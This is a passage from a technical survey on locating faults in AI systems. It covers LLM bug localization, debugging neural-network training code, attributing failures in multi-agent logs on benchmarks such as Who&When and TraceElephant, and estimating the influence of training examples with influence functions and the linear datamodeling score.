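The model may also have seen these public projects during training. As a check, Tamoyan and colleagues masked the file paths in the problem reports, and the result on Verified fell only slightly, from 81.27% to 79.96%, so the model was not simply copying paths from the reports. The small drop is weaker evidence against memorization, because a model that remembers a project may recognize it from the rest of the report or from its folders.

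Other tests show that the results depend on the task. *RepoNav* (2026) found that agents often open the right file but choose the wrong function. In *MM-IssueLoc* (2026), where the problem reports include visual evidence, the best system had a correct file among its first five answers in only 38.96% of cases. The software around the model also made a large difference. When both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent program submitted a valid answer 98.6% of the time, while another did so only 47.1% of the time and found half as many correct files. Stronger models have appeared since then, so current systems may do better.

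The scoring may also understate what the models find because, as *NINJA* (2026) notes, it usually leaves out relevant places that the fix did not edit.

Tests remain useful even when a language model searches for the bug. In *SemLoc* (2026), a model turned its reasoning about what the code should do into checks that run along with the program. If failing tests violate a check and passing tests do not, that supports the model's diagnosis. On 809 real bugs, the tests confirmed about two thirds of the method's first answers, and 93.6% of the confirmed answers were right. The method did not rank the right place first significantly more often than a language model with the same inputs, but it shows a programmer which answers to trust.

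### Faults in programs that train models

A program that trains a neural network can run without errors and still produce a poor model. The cause is often a setting, such as the learning rate (the step size in training), the loss function, or the number of passes through the data. Comparing which lines ran in failing and passing tests helps little, because every training run uses all of these settings.

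*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared four tools made for this problem. Neuralint checks the program against 23 fixed rules without training anything. DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT monitor training for symptoms such as a loss that does not fall. DeepFD uses classifiers to recognize each kind of fault from the way training went. To teach the classifiers, its developers altered the settings of working programs and trained the resulting models.

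The comparison used 22 faults, 13 planted and 9 real. The real ones came from a collection of 58 that programmers had posted online, of which only 9 could be reliably reproduced. Each tool was scored on recall, the share of the known wrong settings it identified. DeepFD had the highest average recall, at 0.31. UMLAUT recommended the softmax function for the last layer in 20 of the 22 programs, but most of those 20 already used it.

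However, a poor model can have many good fixes. If the learning rate is too low, for example, either raising it or training for longer may work. Humbatova and colleagues searched for such alternatives by changing one setting at a time and training each version ten times. They kept every combination that did at least as well as the known fix. On average, they found 69 alternatives for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. When any of these counted as correct, DeepFD's recall rose to 0.61.

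Allowing several answers is right in principle, but the higher figure is generous because recall for each fault is the best value over all the accepted answers. With dozens of accepted answers, a tool that names many settings is likely to match one by luck. DeepFD can name only five kinds of setting, and it named three or four of them for 12 of the 13 planted faults. A fair test would also measure how well a tool does if it names the most common settings every time.

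### Repeated runs of a team of agents

An agent can act differently each time it gets the same request, so a developer can repeat one task many times and compare the failed runs with the successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called FAMAS that does this. It reruns the failed task 20 times. A language model then converts each log into a list of entries, each with an agent, an action and the resulting state, and groups entries that mean the same thing in different words. FAMAS counts how often each entry occurs in failed and successful runs, scores the entries in the original run, and returns the one with the highest score.

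On Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which human experts had marked the responsible agent and step, FAMAS named the right agent in 57.61% of cases and the right step in 29.35%. With plain Ochiai instead of its own formula, it named the right step in 21.74%. Random choice did so in 14.36%, and the best of six methods that asked the language model GPT-4o to judge the log did so in 19.68%.

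Most of this advantage came from 58 long runs of one hand-built system, where FAMAS found the right step in 41.38% of cases. On the other 126 runs, which were short, it found the right step in 23.81%. The best GPT-4o method found it in 25.51% of the short runs, though its prompt included the correct answer to the task.

The formula itself may explain part of the result. It multiplies a score based on failed and successful runs by several factors, one of which is

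α = 1 + log_(1/λ)(f)

where f is the number of times the entry occurs in the original failed run. Ge and colleagues set λ to 0.9. An action that occurs once then has α = 1, while one that occurs twice has α ≈ 7.6. The other factors rarely differ by that much, so the method strongly favours actions that the failed run repeated. This suits agents that keep retrying a bad web search, as in the paper's main example. It would work badly for an agent that makes one irreversible mistake. When Ge and colleagues took out the parts of the formula that depend on repetition, the number of correct steps fell from 54 to 43. They also chose λ = 0.9 from a range of values where it was among the best on the same 184 runs, so the result on new failures may be somewhat lower.

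On a difficult task, the system may also fail on every rerun, leaving no successes for comparison. The Tarantula formula is then undefined because it divides by the number of successful runs. Ochiai still gives a score, but it only reflects the share of failed runs that contain an action, so a planning step that begins every run would rank near the top.

Rerunning the agents also takes time and a safe environment. FAMAS needed 105 minutes per failure on average, nearly all of it for rerunning the agents and processing their logs. With 5 reruns instead of 20, it still found 46 correct steps on average. The refund agent would need a simulated bank, or each rerun might pay the customer again.

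Suppose the shop had one and ran the refund task 20 times, and the agent paid 80 euros exactly when the search returned the old policy first. The bad search and the wrong payment would occur in the same runs, so Ochiai would give both a score of 1. The missing date check would score lower, because the agent skips the check in the successful runs too. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that localization does not establish whether a proposed change would resolve the failure. To find out whether a date check would have prevented the overpayment, someone has to add one and run the agent again.

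## Judging the cause from the record of one agent run

Often there are no other runs to compare. In the refund case, the money has left the account and the shop has the log of only one run. A person can read the log and judge where the run went wrong. A language model can do the same in seconds, without the agent's code or a simulated bank. How often these judgements count as correct depends partly on who decides the correct answer.

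### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When to test language models as judges. This is the benchmark on which FAMAS found the right step in 29% of cases. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of these systems, each a small team of agents for one question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, including one that browses the web and one that reads files. The questions come from two public test sets, GAIA and AssistantBench, and usually require the agents to look things up in several places. CaptainAgent's logs have at most ten steps, while Magentic-One's have 5 to 130.

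The three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs. When an agent had failed to find a fact on the web, for example, they had to visit the same pages to check whether it was there.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o for the culprit in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the question and the whole log, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log from the beginning and decides after each step whether that step contains a mistake. The first "yes" ends the search.
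- Binary search: the model reads the whole log and says which half contains the mistake. It then gets only that half, and so on until one step is left.

Each method has a weakness. A model that reads the refund log one step at a time reaches the old policy at step 3 before it reaches the overpayment, so it may find nothing wrong. A model that reads the whole log at once has the overpayment in its input, but it has to pick out the bad search from all the other steps. Binary search needs at most four questions for ten steps, but one wrong answer discards the half that contains the mistake.

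The table gives GPT-4o's average accuracy over the short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the question in the prompt.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, come from different methods. The step result is also close to random choice. Naagarajan and Streif calculate a chance rate of 12% for the short logs instead of 19%, which would lower the random average to about 8%. The step-by-step method compares slightly better with that average, but its result is still poor.

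On the long logs, 43% of GPT-4o's all-at-once answers were within five steps of the labelled step, compared with 34% of its step-by-step answers. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the all-at-once method to choose an agent and then going through only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the long logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but it used almost nine times as much text as the all-at-once method. On the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, all three basic methods had a step accuracy near zero.

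The judgements were more useful when combined across runs. In the Magentic-One runs, all three methods attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent most often, and so did the experts. This could help a developer decide which agent to work on first, though a judge biased towards blaming the web-browsing agent would also have agreed with the experts on this.

### Better judges

*Scope Delineation Before Localization*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, splits the task into two stages. In the first, the model lists suspicious steps, such as those where an agent exceeds its role or repeats a command. In the second, it reads the whole log with those steps pointed out. With this method, and without seeing the correct answers, GPT-4o named the right step in 33.3% of the short logs and 27.8% of the long ones.

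As a control, Sun and colleagues pointed out steps at random. That gave 31.8% on the short logs, so the choice of steps contributed almost nothing there, and most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the new prompt. On the long logs, random steps gave only 14.8%, so the list helped.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, pass the log through a language model without asking for its opinion. They record the model's activations at each step and train a small network to rank the steps from them. The training data are 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, collected separately from Who&When. This method found the right step in 45.4% of the short logs and 33.3% of the long ones, the best results in the paper's comparison of October 2026.

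Recent language models may do about as well when asked directly. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, also from October 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52.4% of the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 short and 28 long logs, where one long log would change the score by 3.6 points. Jin and colleagues got much lower scores with GPT-5.6 Luna, a model of the same generation, which reached 32% on the short logs and 19% on the long ones when it went step by step.

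Current judges therefore find the labelled step in about half of the short logs at best, and in a third or a little more of the long ones. This is a large improvement on 2025, but a judge's answer for a long log is still more likely to be wrong than right.

### What fuller records change

Finding the cause is difficult partly because the Who&When logs record what the agents wrote, but not all the input they received. Suppose the shop uses one agent to find the policy and another to pay, and the log shows the second agent deciding on 80 euros. If the first agent passed on the text of the policy without its date, the fault is probably in the handover. If the date was there, the second agent overlooked it. Without the second agent's input, a reader of the log cannot tell which happened. Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures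 from such logs.

Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single agent that works on software. A small program sat between the agents and the language model and recorded every request and reply. Each log therefore includes the instructions, earlier messages and tool results that an agent received at each step. Each log also comes with a description of the system and its code, and an environment for running the system again.

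The best method that only read the logs was an agent in which GPT-4o could look up the input and output of any step before answering. With the full record and the correct answer to the task, it identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues describe the gain of 13 percentage points for steps as a 76% improvement, which is relative to the 17%. Removing the inputs reduced step accuracy the most, to 19%, while removing the description of the system reduced it to 23%.

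This is good evidence that the missing inputs matter, because the runs, the labels and the judging model stayed the same. Even so, the judge missed the labelled step in 70% of runs. Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In the Magentic-One runs, GPT-4o found 52% of the labelled steps that were in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan often looks reasonable until later steps fail.

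The ranking of the three basic methods also changed. The all-at-once method found the right step in 28% of TraceElephant runs, compared with 17% for step by step and 13% for binary search. The advantage of going step by step in Who&When therefore does not seem to be general. Chen and colleagues think that the longer records overloaded the model when it received them piece by piece.

Scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, since TraceElephant labels the step at which failure became inevitable rather than the earliest correctable step. Scores can also differ between papers that use the same benchmark. With the all-at-once method, Jin and colleagues got 15% from GPT-5.6 Luna on the CaptainAgent part of TraceElephant and 8% on the Magentic-One part. Chen and colleagues had earlier reported more than 22% on both parts from the older GPT-4o.

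### How firm the labels are

All of these scores depend on the experts' labels being correct, but each of the three experts who labelled Who&When was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The group then discussed those labels until everyone agreed.

For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured agreement before the discussion using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. That is reasonable agreement for a hard task, but one expert would still have marked another's answer wrong in plenty of cases. It is unclear how many runs the figures cover, because the paper describes dividing the runs among the annotators in that round.

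Discussion among annotators makes their labels consistent, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators have neither a guaranteed correct action to replace the mistake nor a way to continue the run from there. Their label for the decisive step is therefore an untested prediction about how the run would have gone without the mistake.

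Yeh and colleagues use a looser definition. A step counts if it was a mistake given what came before, nothing later corrected it, and it contributed to the failure. Several steps can count, and correcting one would not necessarily make the run succeed. This definition is easier to apply to a log, although a reader still has to judge which steps contributed to the failure.

A single label also leaves out a lot when a run contains many mistakes. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs with errors marked by people, Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one error in 81.1% of the runs and an average of four per run. Some of these errors may be harmless, and others may result from earlier ones, so they are not necessarily all separate causes. But the step that a benchmark treats as correct is still one of several that could have been chosen. When Naagarajan and Streif scored GPT-4o against a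 single step in each TRAIL run, its answer never matched that step exactly and was within two steps of it in 18% of runs.

Three experts marked logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One for MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues. They often disagreed about what a correct run looks like, and the benchmark keeps their disagreements. Each expert could mark any number of steps and had to explain what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one.

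The benchmark ranks the steps in each log by how many experts marked them. To get a ranking from a language model, In and colleagues ask it three times and count how often it names each step. The score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the steps that most experts marked are near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the short logs, compared with 0.31. Asking three different models once each usually worked better than asking one model three times, and scored as high as 0.50 on the long logs.

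According to In and colleagues, models looked weak at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. The results support part of that claim. Naming a step that one of three experts also marked is hardly a serious error, but an exact-match score would often count it as wrong. However, the comparison with Who&When changes the score as well as the labels. A ranked list gets partial credit for several guesses, so 0.44 cannot be compared directly with an accuracy of 14%. The new score also measures only whether the models agree with the experts.

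### Scoring well without reading the log

If the label is usually on the last step, a program can get a high score by always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif showed this in October 2026 with SILENT-Bench, their collection of airline and retail customer-service runs that fail without an error message. In three sets of runs where most failures were omissions, the last step was the right answer 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the logs, scored lower on all three.

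This is largely because the convention for labeling omissions puts the label where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. GPT-4o seems to have used a different criterion. In the set where the last step was the correct answer 67% of the time, GPT-4o blamed one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 runs that had at least six steps.

Naagarajan and Streif tested this explanation with another judge, Mistral-Small-24B. When they told it that the correct answer for an omission was the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. It still did worse than always naming the last step, but much of its apparent error had come from a different definition of "decisive".

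A replay on a copy of the database can check the label only if some step made success impossible. This was true of 66 of the 596 failed runs in the main set, or 11%. The share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks.

It also depended on the agent. On the airline tasks, 35% of failures had such a step with Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, and none of 30 did with Mistral-Small-24B. In other benchmarks, the share was 7.6% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, and 63.3% and 87.4% for the retail and telecom parts of τ²-bench, another set of customer-service tasks. The share also depended on when a run counted as lost. For the coding agent, it was 7.6% if a run was lost when the official patch no longer made the program pass its tests, and 52.4% if a run was lost as soon as the patch no longer fit the edited files.

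The remaining failures may still have been caused by a step whose correction would have led the agent to finish the task. Finding that step would require letting the agent continue after the correction, which this replay does not do.

When the replay found a step that made success impossible, always blaming the step at the same position in the run was hardly better than guessing. On 38 such failures, the best fixed position was right 44.2% of the time, and a randomly chosen step was right 42.5% of the time. Both figures are high because many of these runs were very short.

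Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how far a method exceeds a positional baseline, which they call its positional lift:

L = Acc − A_pos

Acc is the method's step accuracy, and A_pos is the accuracy of the best of three fixed rules, which always pick the first, middle or last step. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, so that it isn't tested on the runs used to choose it, and the score is averaged over many such splits. A method gets credit only if its lift is statistically distinguishable from zero after adjusting for the number of methods tested.

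They tested 30 combinations of methods and data, and six passed. All six had a language model look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. None of the methods they ran on agent logs passed, but several published systems did, judging by the scores their developers reported on Who&When. The table compares these scores with that of the best fixed answer, which was always choosing the first step for the short logs (15.9%) and the last step for the long ones (12.1%).

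| System | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, passes | 27.6%, passes |
| CHIEF | not tested | 29.3%, passes |
| AgenTracer (two versions on short logs) | 42.9% and 37.3%, both pass | 20.7%, does not pass |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, passes | 17.2%, does not pass |
| Best method in the original Who&When study | 25.4%, does not pass | 8.6%, does not pass |

Other fixed answers are harder to beat than these three. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the short logs, slightly more than the best method in the original study. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score well above that. ReCast, which was not part of this comparison, scores about 20 points above the best fixed step number on both the short and the long logs.

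A positive lift shows that a method uses something other than those fixed positions, but not that the named step caused the failure. A lift of zero doesn't prove that a method ignores the log either, because a judge can read the log carefully and apply a different definition from the annotators, as Mistral-Small-24B did. The correction is still worth making because it needs only the labels that a benchmark already publishes. Without it, a score of 67% could come from analysing agent failures or from a tendency to name the last step.

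### What happens inside the judging model

A model that names the wrong step may still have picked up some sign of the right one. *A Mechanistic Study* looked for such signs in seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, while they read Who&When logs. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. For each step, the probe computes a score

s(x) = w · x̂ + b

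where x̂ is the activation at the step's last token, rescaled to a common range, and w and b are numbers learned from logs with known labels. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer.

The probes found the labelled step more often than the models' own answers did, for every model and both kinds of log. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 47.6% on the short logs and the best of three prompts scored 14.3%. On the long logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The paper concludes that the models contain more information about the failure than their answers show.

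It then tried a method called grafting to make the models use this information. Some attention heads often attend to the labelled step when the model is about to answer, and others contribute most to the step number the model writes. Grafting picks a step by a vote among the first group, then adjusts the second group so that the model is more likely to write that step's number. The method needs labelled logs to choose the heads, but no label for the log being judged. For Qwen 2.5 7B, grafting raised accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short logs and from 7.1% to 10.7% on the long ones. It was also more accurate than the best prompt for the other six models.

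"Knowing" is a strong word for this result. The probe learned from examples the experts had labeled, while the prompted model saw none, so the probe may have picked up the annotators' habits along with signs of real mistakes. Activations can also carry information about a step's position in the log, and the study did not compare its probes with a positional baseline. For these small models, always naming the second step is right more often on the full set of short logs than any of the prompts, and for two of the models it is also right more often than grafting. Most of the probes scored far above this baseline, so position alone probably does not explain their success.

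Jin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of many places in the model but did not state how they chose the one they reported. If they chose the probe that did best on the test logs, the reported accuracy is too high. They also found that the raw activations for labelled steps look much like those for other steps. This is another reason for caution, although a probe can pick up a small consistent difference that an overall comparison misses. The gain from grafting is better evidence that the models contain usable information, because grafting changes their answers, but the gain still measures agreement with the same labels.

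### What a reading can establish without a rerun

A complete log can establish what happened. In the refund case, it can show that the figure of 80 euros first appeared in the search result at step 3, that the document had an old date, and that the agent's input at step 5 included that date. If the shop's instructions required a date check, the log can also show that the agent broke a rule. Careful readers should agree on these points, and if a language model cites the relevant lines, its answer is easy to check.

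However, a log may not show that the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif gave Mistral-Small-24B the logs of 660 customer-service runs, 64 of which had succeeded, and it classified 99% of the runs as failures. Ranking the runs by the probability of failure it assigned was no better than chance, and counting the steps did better. Success in these tasks depends on the final state of the database, and a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one.

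They got the best detection from the agent's activations, which an ordinary log does not contain. They measured how far each step's activations were from those in successful runs and scored a run by its most unusual step. A failed run scored higher than a successful one in 79% of pairs, compared with 72% when runs were scored by their number of steps. They then combined this signal with two others and allowed false alarms on 10% of successful runs. Even with the combined signal, only a quarter of the alerts would be real failures if 5% of runs fail.

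A reader also cannot tell from the log alone whether a correction would have worked. After a better search, the refund agent might still have paid the wrong amount for another reason. Even a judge that always matched the experts would only be repeating their prediction of whether the correction would have worked.

Reading the log can still reduce the number of corrections to try. In the CaptainAgent part of TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' method put the labelled step first in 36% of runs and among its first five choices in 78%. Five guesses cover a good part of a short run, so some of that success is luck. But if each rerun takes several minutes and requires a simulated bank, it makes sense to start with the steps that look most suspicious.

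## Predicting the effect of removing training examples

The log of the refund run can show that the agent relied on the first document in its search results, but not where that habit came from. Suppose the shop fine-tuned its model on 20,000 old refund tickets. To find out whether one of them made the model more likely to write 80 euros, an engineer could remove that ticket, train the model again and compare the two models. This experiment, called leave-one-out retraining, is the but-for test applied to a training example. If m is the measured behaviour, such as the probability of writing 80, and θ(D) is the parameters that result from training on the dataset D, the effect of removing the example z is

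m(θ(D without z)) − m(θ(D))

Training is partly random. The examples arrive in a random order, and a model trained from scratch also starts from random parameters, so two runs on the same data give two different models. Suppose the probability of writing 80 varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and removing one ticket lowers it by 0.1 points on average. To measure that effect with a standard error half its size, the engineer would need 3,200 runs with the ticket and 3,200 without it. Testing all 20,000 tickets this way would take about 64 million runs.

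*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) calls leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example from a large dataset has a real effect, but a tiny one compared with the differences between training runs. Since even one extra run of a large language model's original training is usually too expensive, most attribution methods instead estimate what retraining would produce.

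### The influence function

An influence function estimates what would happen if an example had slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates to no weight at all. Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples and θ* the parameters that minimize it. Now give the example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + (ε/N) · L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1 removes the example. At the minimum, the gradient is zero for every value of ε:

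∇J(θ_ε) + (ε/N) · ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + (1/N) · ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Solving for dθ/dε and multiplying by −1, for removal, gives the estimated shift in the parameters. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the behaviour gives the influence estimate:

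effect of removing z ≈ (1/N) · ∇m(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

Training on the example pushed the parameters against the gradient on the right. The inverse Hessian gives how far the parameters move when removing the example takes that push away, which is further in directions where the loss is nearly flat than where it is steep. The gradient on the left converts this movement into a change in behaviour.

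The smallest possible example is a model with one parameter that has to summarize the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x, the best θ is the mean, 4. The loss on the number 10 has the gradient 4 − 10 = −6, and the second derivative of J is 1. The behaviour of interest is θ itself, so its gradient is also 1. The estimated effect of removing 10 is

¼ · 1 · 1 · (−6) = −1.5

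The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2. The estimate is too small because the influence function follows a straight line with the slope at ε = 0, while the exact change, 6ε/(4 + ε), follows a curve. For the mean of N numbers, the estimate is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, so with 20,000 numbers the error would hardly matter. Other errors matter more in a neural network, because training may stop before it reaches a minimum, there may be many minima, and the Hessian may have no inverse.

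### Avoiding the full Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, it has about 15 quadrillion entries. Some methods approximate its inverse through repeated multiplications, without constructing the full matrix. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* reports that LiSSA, a common method of this kind, often needs thousands of iterations.

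The usual alternative for large models is EK-FAC, which simplifies the Hessian in four steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters. This matrix has no negative curvature, so adding a small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible.
2. Keep only the block of the matrix that belongs to each layer, and ignore interactions between layers.
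3. Approximate each block by combining two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs.
4. Measure how large the gradients really are along each direction of this approximation, and correct its scale accordingly.

The third step saves the most. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have two million entries in total.

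Gradient similarity is a cruder method that drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the behaviour's gradient and the gradient of the example's loss. A ticket gets a high score if a training step on it would make 80 more likely. TracIn adds up these dot products over several versions of the model saved during training.

Datamodels estimate influence from retrained models instead of a formula. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record the behaviour of each, and fit a linear model that predicts the behaviour from the list of included examples. The fitted weights are the influence scores. This method uses real retraining results, but it needs a great many of them. TRAK is a related method that needs less computation. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) describes it as treating the trained network as a linear function of its parameters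 and computing influences for that simpler function. TRAK also compresses the gradients by random projection, and its users often average over several trained models.

Two recent methods estimate influence from which losses rise and fall together. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, repeatedly nudge the parameters around their trained values. If the loss on a ticket and the loss on the refund prompt tend to move together, the ticket gets a high influence score. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, compare losses across a set of separately fine-tuned models instead. One version of their method needs no gradients, and they applied it to OpenAI's GPT models. A shop that rents its model could use such a method on its own tickets, but not on the vendor's training data.

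### The linear datamodeling score

Since the effect of one example is so hard to measure, researchers usually test these methods on large groups. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is now the standard measure. Computing it takes five steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually containing half of the examples.
2. Train several models on each subset and average their behaviour on one test input, called a query.
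3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour, across subsets.
5. Repeat this for many queries and take the average.

A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives about 0. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, we can check every subset of two. The influence scores for including each number are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 1.5, which are the estimated effects of removing each number with the sign reversed.

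| Training half | Sum of scores | Mean after "retraining" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1, 3 | −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2, 3 | −0.75 | 2.5 |
| 1, 10 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 2, 10 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 3, 10 | 1.25 | 6.5 |

Both columns are in the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though the real change from the original mean of 4 is twice the predicted change in every row. A rank correlation measures only whether a method gets the order right.

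The third step also assumes that influences add up. They do for the mean when all subsets have the same size, but they may not for the shop's model. Suppose two tickets are identical and either is enough to teach the model a habit. As with the redundant messages in Sharma's payment system, removing only one changes nothing. Each ticket therefore has an influence of zero, and the sum wrongly predicts that removing both would change nothing. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that datasets with different joint effects can have identical individual scores.

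Random variation between training runs also lowers the LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for this effect, stated for the ordinary correlation coefficient:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset. λ is the variance in the model's behaviour between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance between subsets. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, λ was 3.43 for the median query. Even a perfect attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one model per subset, or 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, λ was 0.39, and a perfect method would score 0.96 with five models per subset.

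Because λ can be estimated from as few as two models per subset, Vary and colleagues could correct for the noise. They reproduced the usual five-model LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings, but their full experiments still used 12,000 trained image classifiers and 8,000 fine-tuned copies of GPT-2.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The table below gives scores from four papers. The last rows come from *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which studies simulated robots that learn to move by trial and error.

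| Model and data | Method | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on WikiText-2 (Vary and colleagues) | EK-FAC, averaged over ten models | 0.464 |
| Pythia-14M, a very small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia (Kreer and colleagues) | EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Same | Gradient similarity | 0.198 |
| Same | Bayesian influence function | 0.110 |
| Image classifier on ImageNet (Khaddaj and colleagues) | TRAK | 0.21 |
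| Four-legged robot "Ant" (Liu and colleagues) | RL-IF | 0.19 |
| Same | TracIn | 0.06 |
| Two-legged robot "HalfCheetah" (Liu and colleagues) | RL-IF | 0.22 |
| Same | TracIn | 0.14 |

These numbers are modest. A rank correlation of 0.464 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranking. Random variation between runs cannot be the main reason for that result, since it would still have allowed a correlation of about 0.96. It may matter more for ImageNet, where Khaddaj and colleagues blame both the randomness of training and the limits of current methods.

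The rows are also not strictly comparable. For example, the formula that Kreer and colleagues print ranks the queries within each retrained model, while the usual LDS ranks the subsets for each query. They report standard deviations above 0.1 for all three methods, so EK-FAC's small lead over plain gradient similarity may not be meaningful.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better approximation of the Hessian raises the scores. The researchers used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, and trained 5,000 models for each setting. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, and finally EK-FAC without its fourth step.

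The step that lowered LDS the most depended on how long the network had trained. After 10 passes through the data, switching from the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the total drop in LDS, although it contributed less than 4% of the approximation error. After 1,000 passes it accounted for only 5% of the drop, while ignoring interactions between layers accounted for 47%. This makes sense because the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out shrinks as the network fits its training data. These results are good evidence that the approximations reduce accuracy in small networks. We don't know whether the same order holds for transformers, since nobody can compute the exact Hessian of a large one.

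#### Models that produce their own training data

Reinforcement learning complicates the leave-one-out experiment. A model trained this way learns from rewards for its own actions, so removing one experience changes the model, and the changed model collects different experiences. Liu and colleagues therefore define the effect of an experience as what changes when one use of it is removed from one training update and all later training continues, including the collection of new data. Their RL-IF method follows a small change in the parameters through each of these later updates.

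A training example that seems harmful when judged by the next update can still help the final model, as some experiences did in a simulated Moon landing. TracIn measures only the immediate effect, which probably explains much of its lower score in the table.

RL-IF scored almost the same with and without the part of the calculation that tracks changes in future data: 0.192 and 0.191 for Ant, and 0.218 both times for HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues conclude that this part can often be left out. However, the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, which gives changes in the data little time to build up. An agent that trains for hundreds of rounds could behave differently.

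#### Cheaper tests for larger models

Researchers can retrain GPT-2 small thousands of times, but not a current commercial model. They can instead compute the influence scores on a smaller model. On ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues found that scores from classifiers 1,000 times smaller predicted the large classifier's behaviour nearly as well as its own scores did, with an LDS of 0.19 compared with 0.21. But this works only if the small model behaves like the large one, and a small model may not have a failure that appears only in capable agents.

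Another way is to replace retraining with a quicker test. To compute the tail-patch score, researchers train the finished model a little further on the top-ranked examples and measure how much more likely the output becomes. In *LoRIF* (2026), methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score, except for one that compares the model's internal representations. The paper concludes that the quick test can be used for frontier models. This is plausible, but the agreement was found in models small enough to retrain, and adding an example at the end of training is not the same as leaving it out from the start.

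### Objections to influence functions

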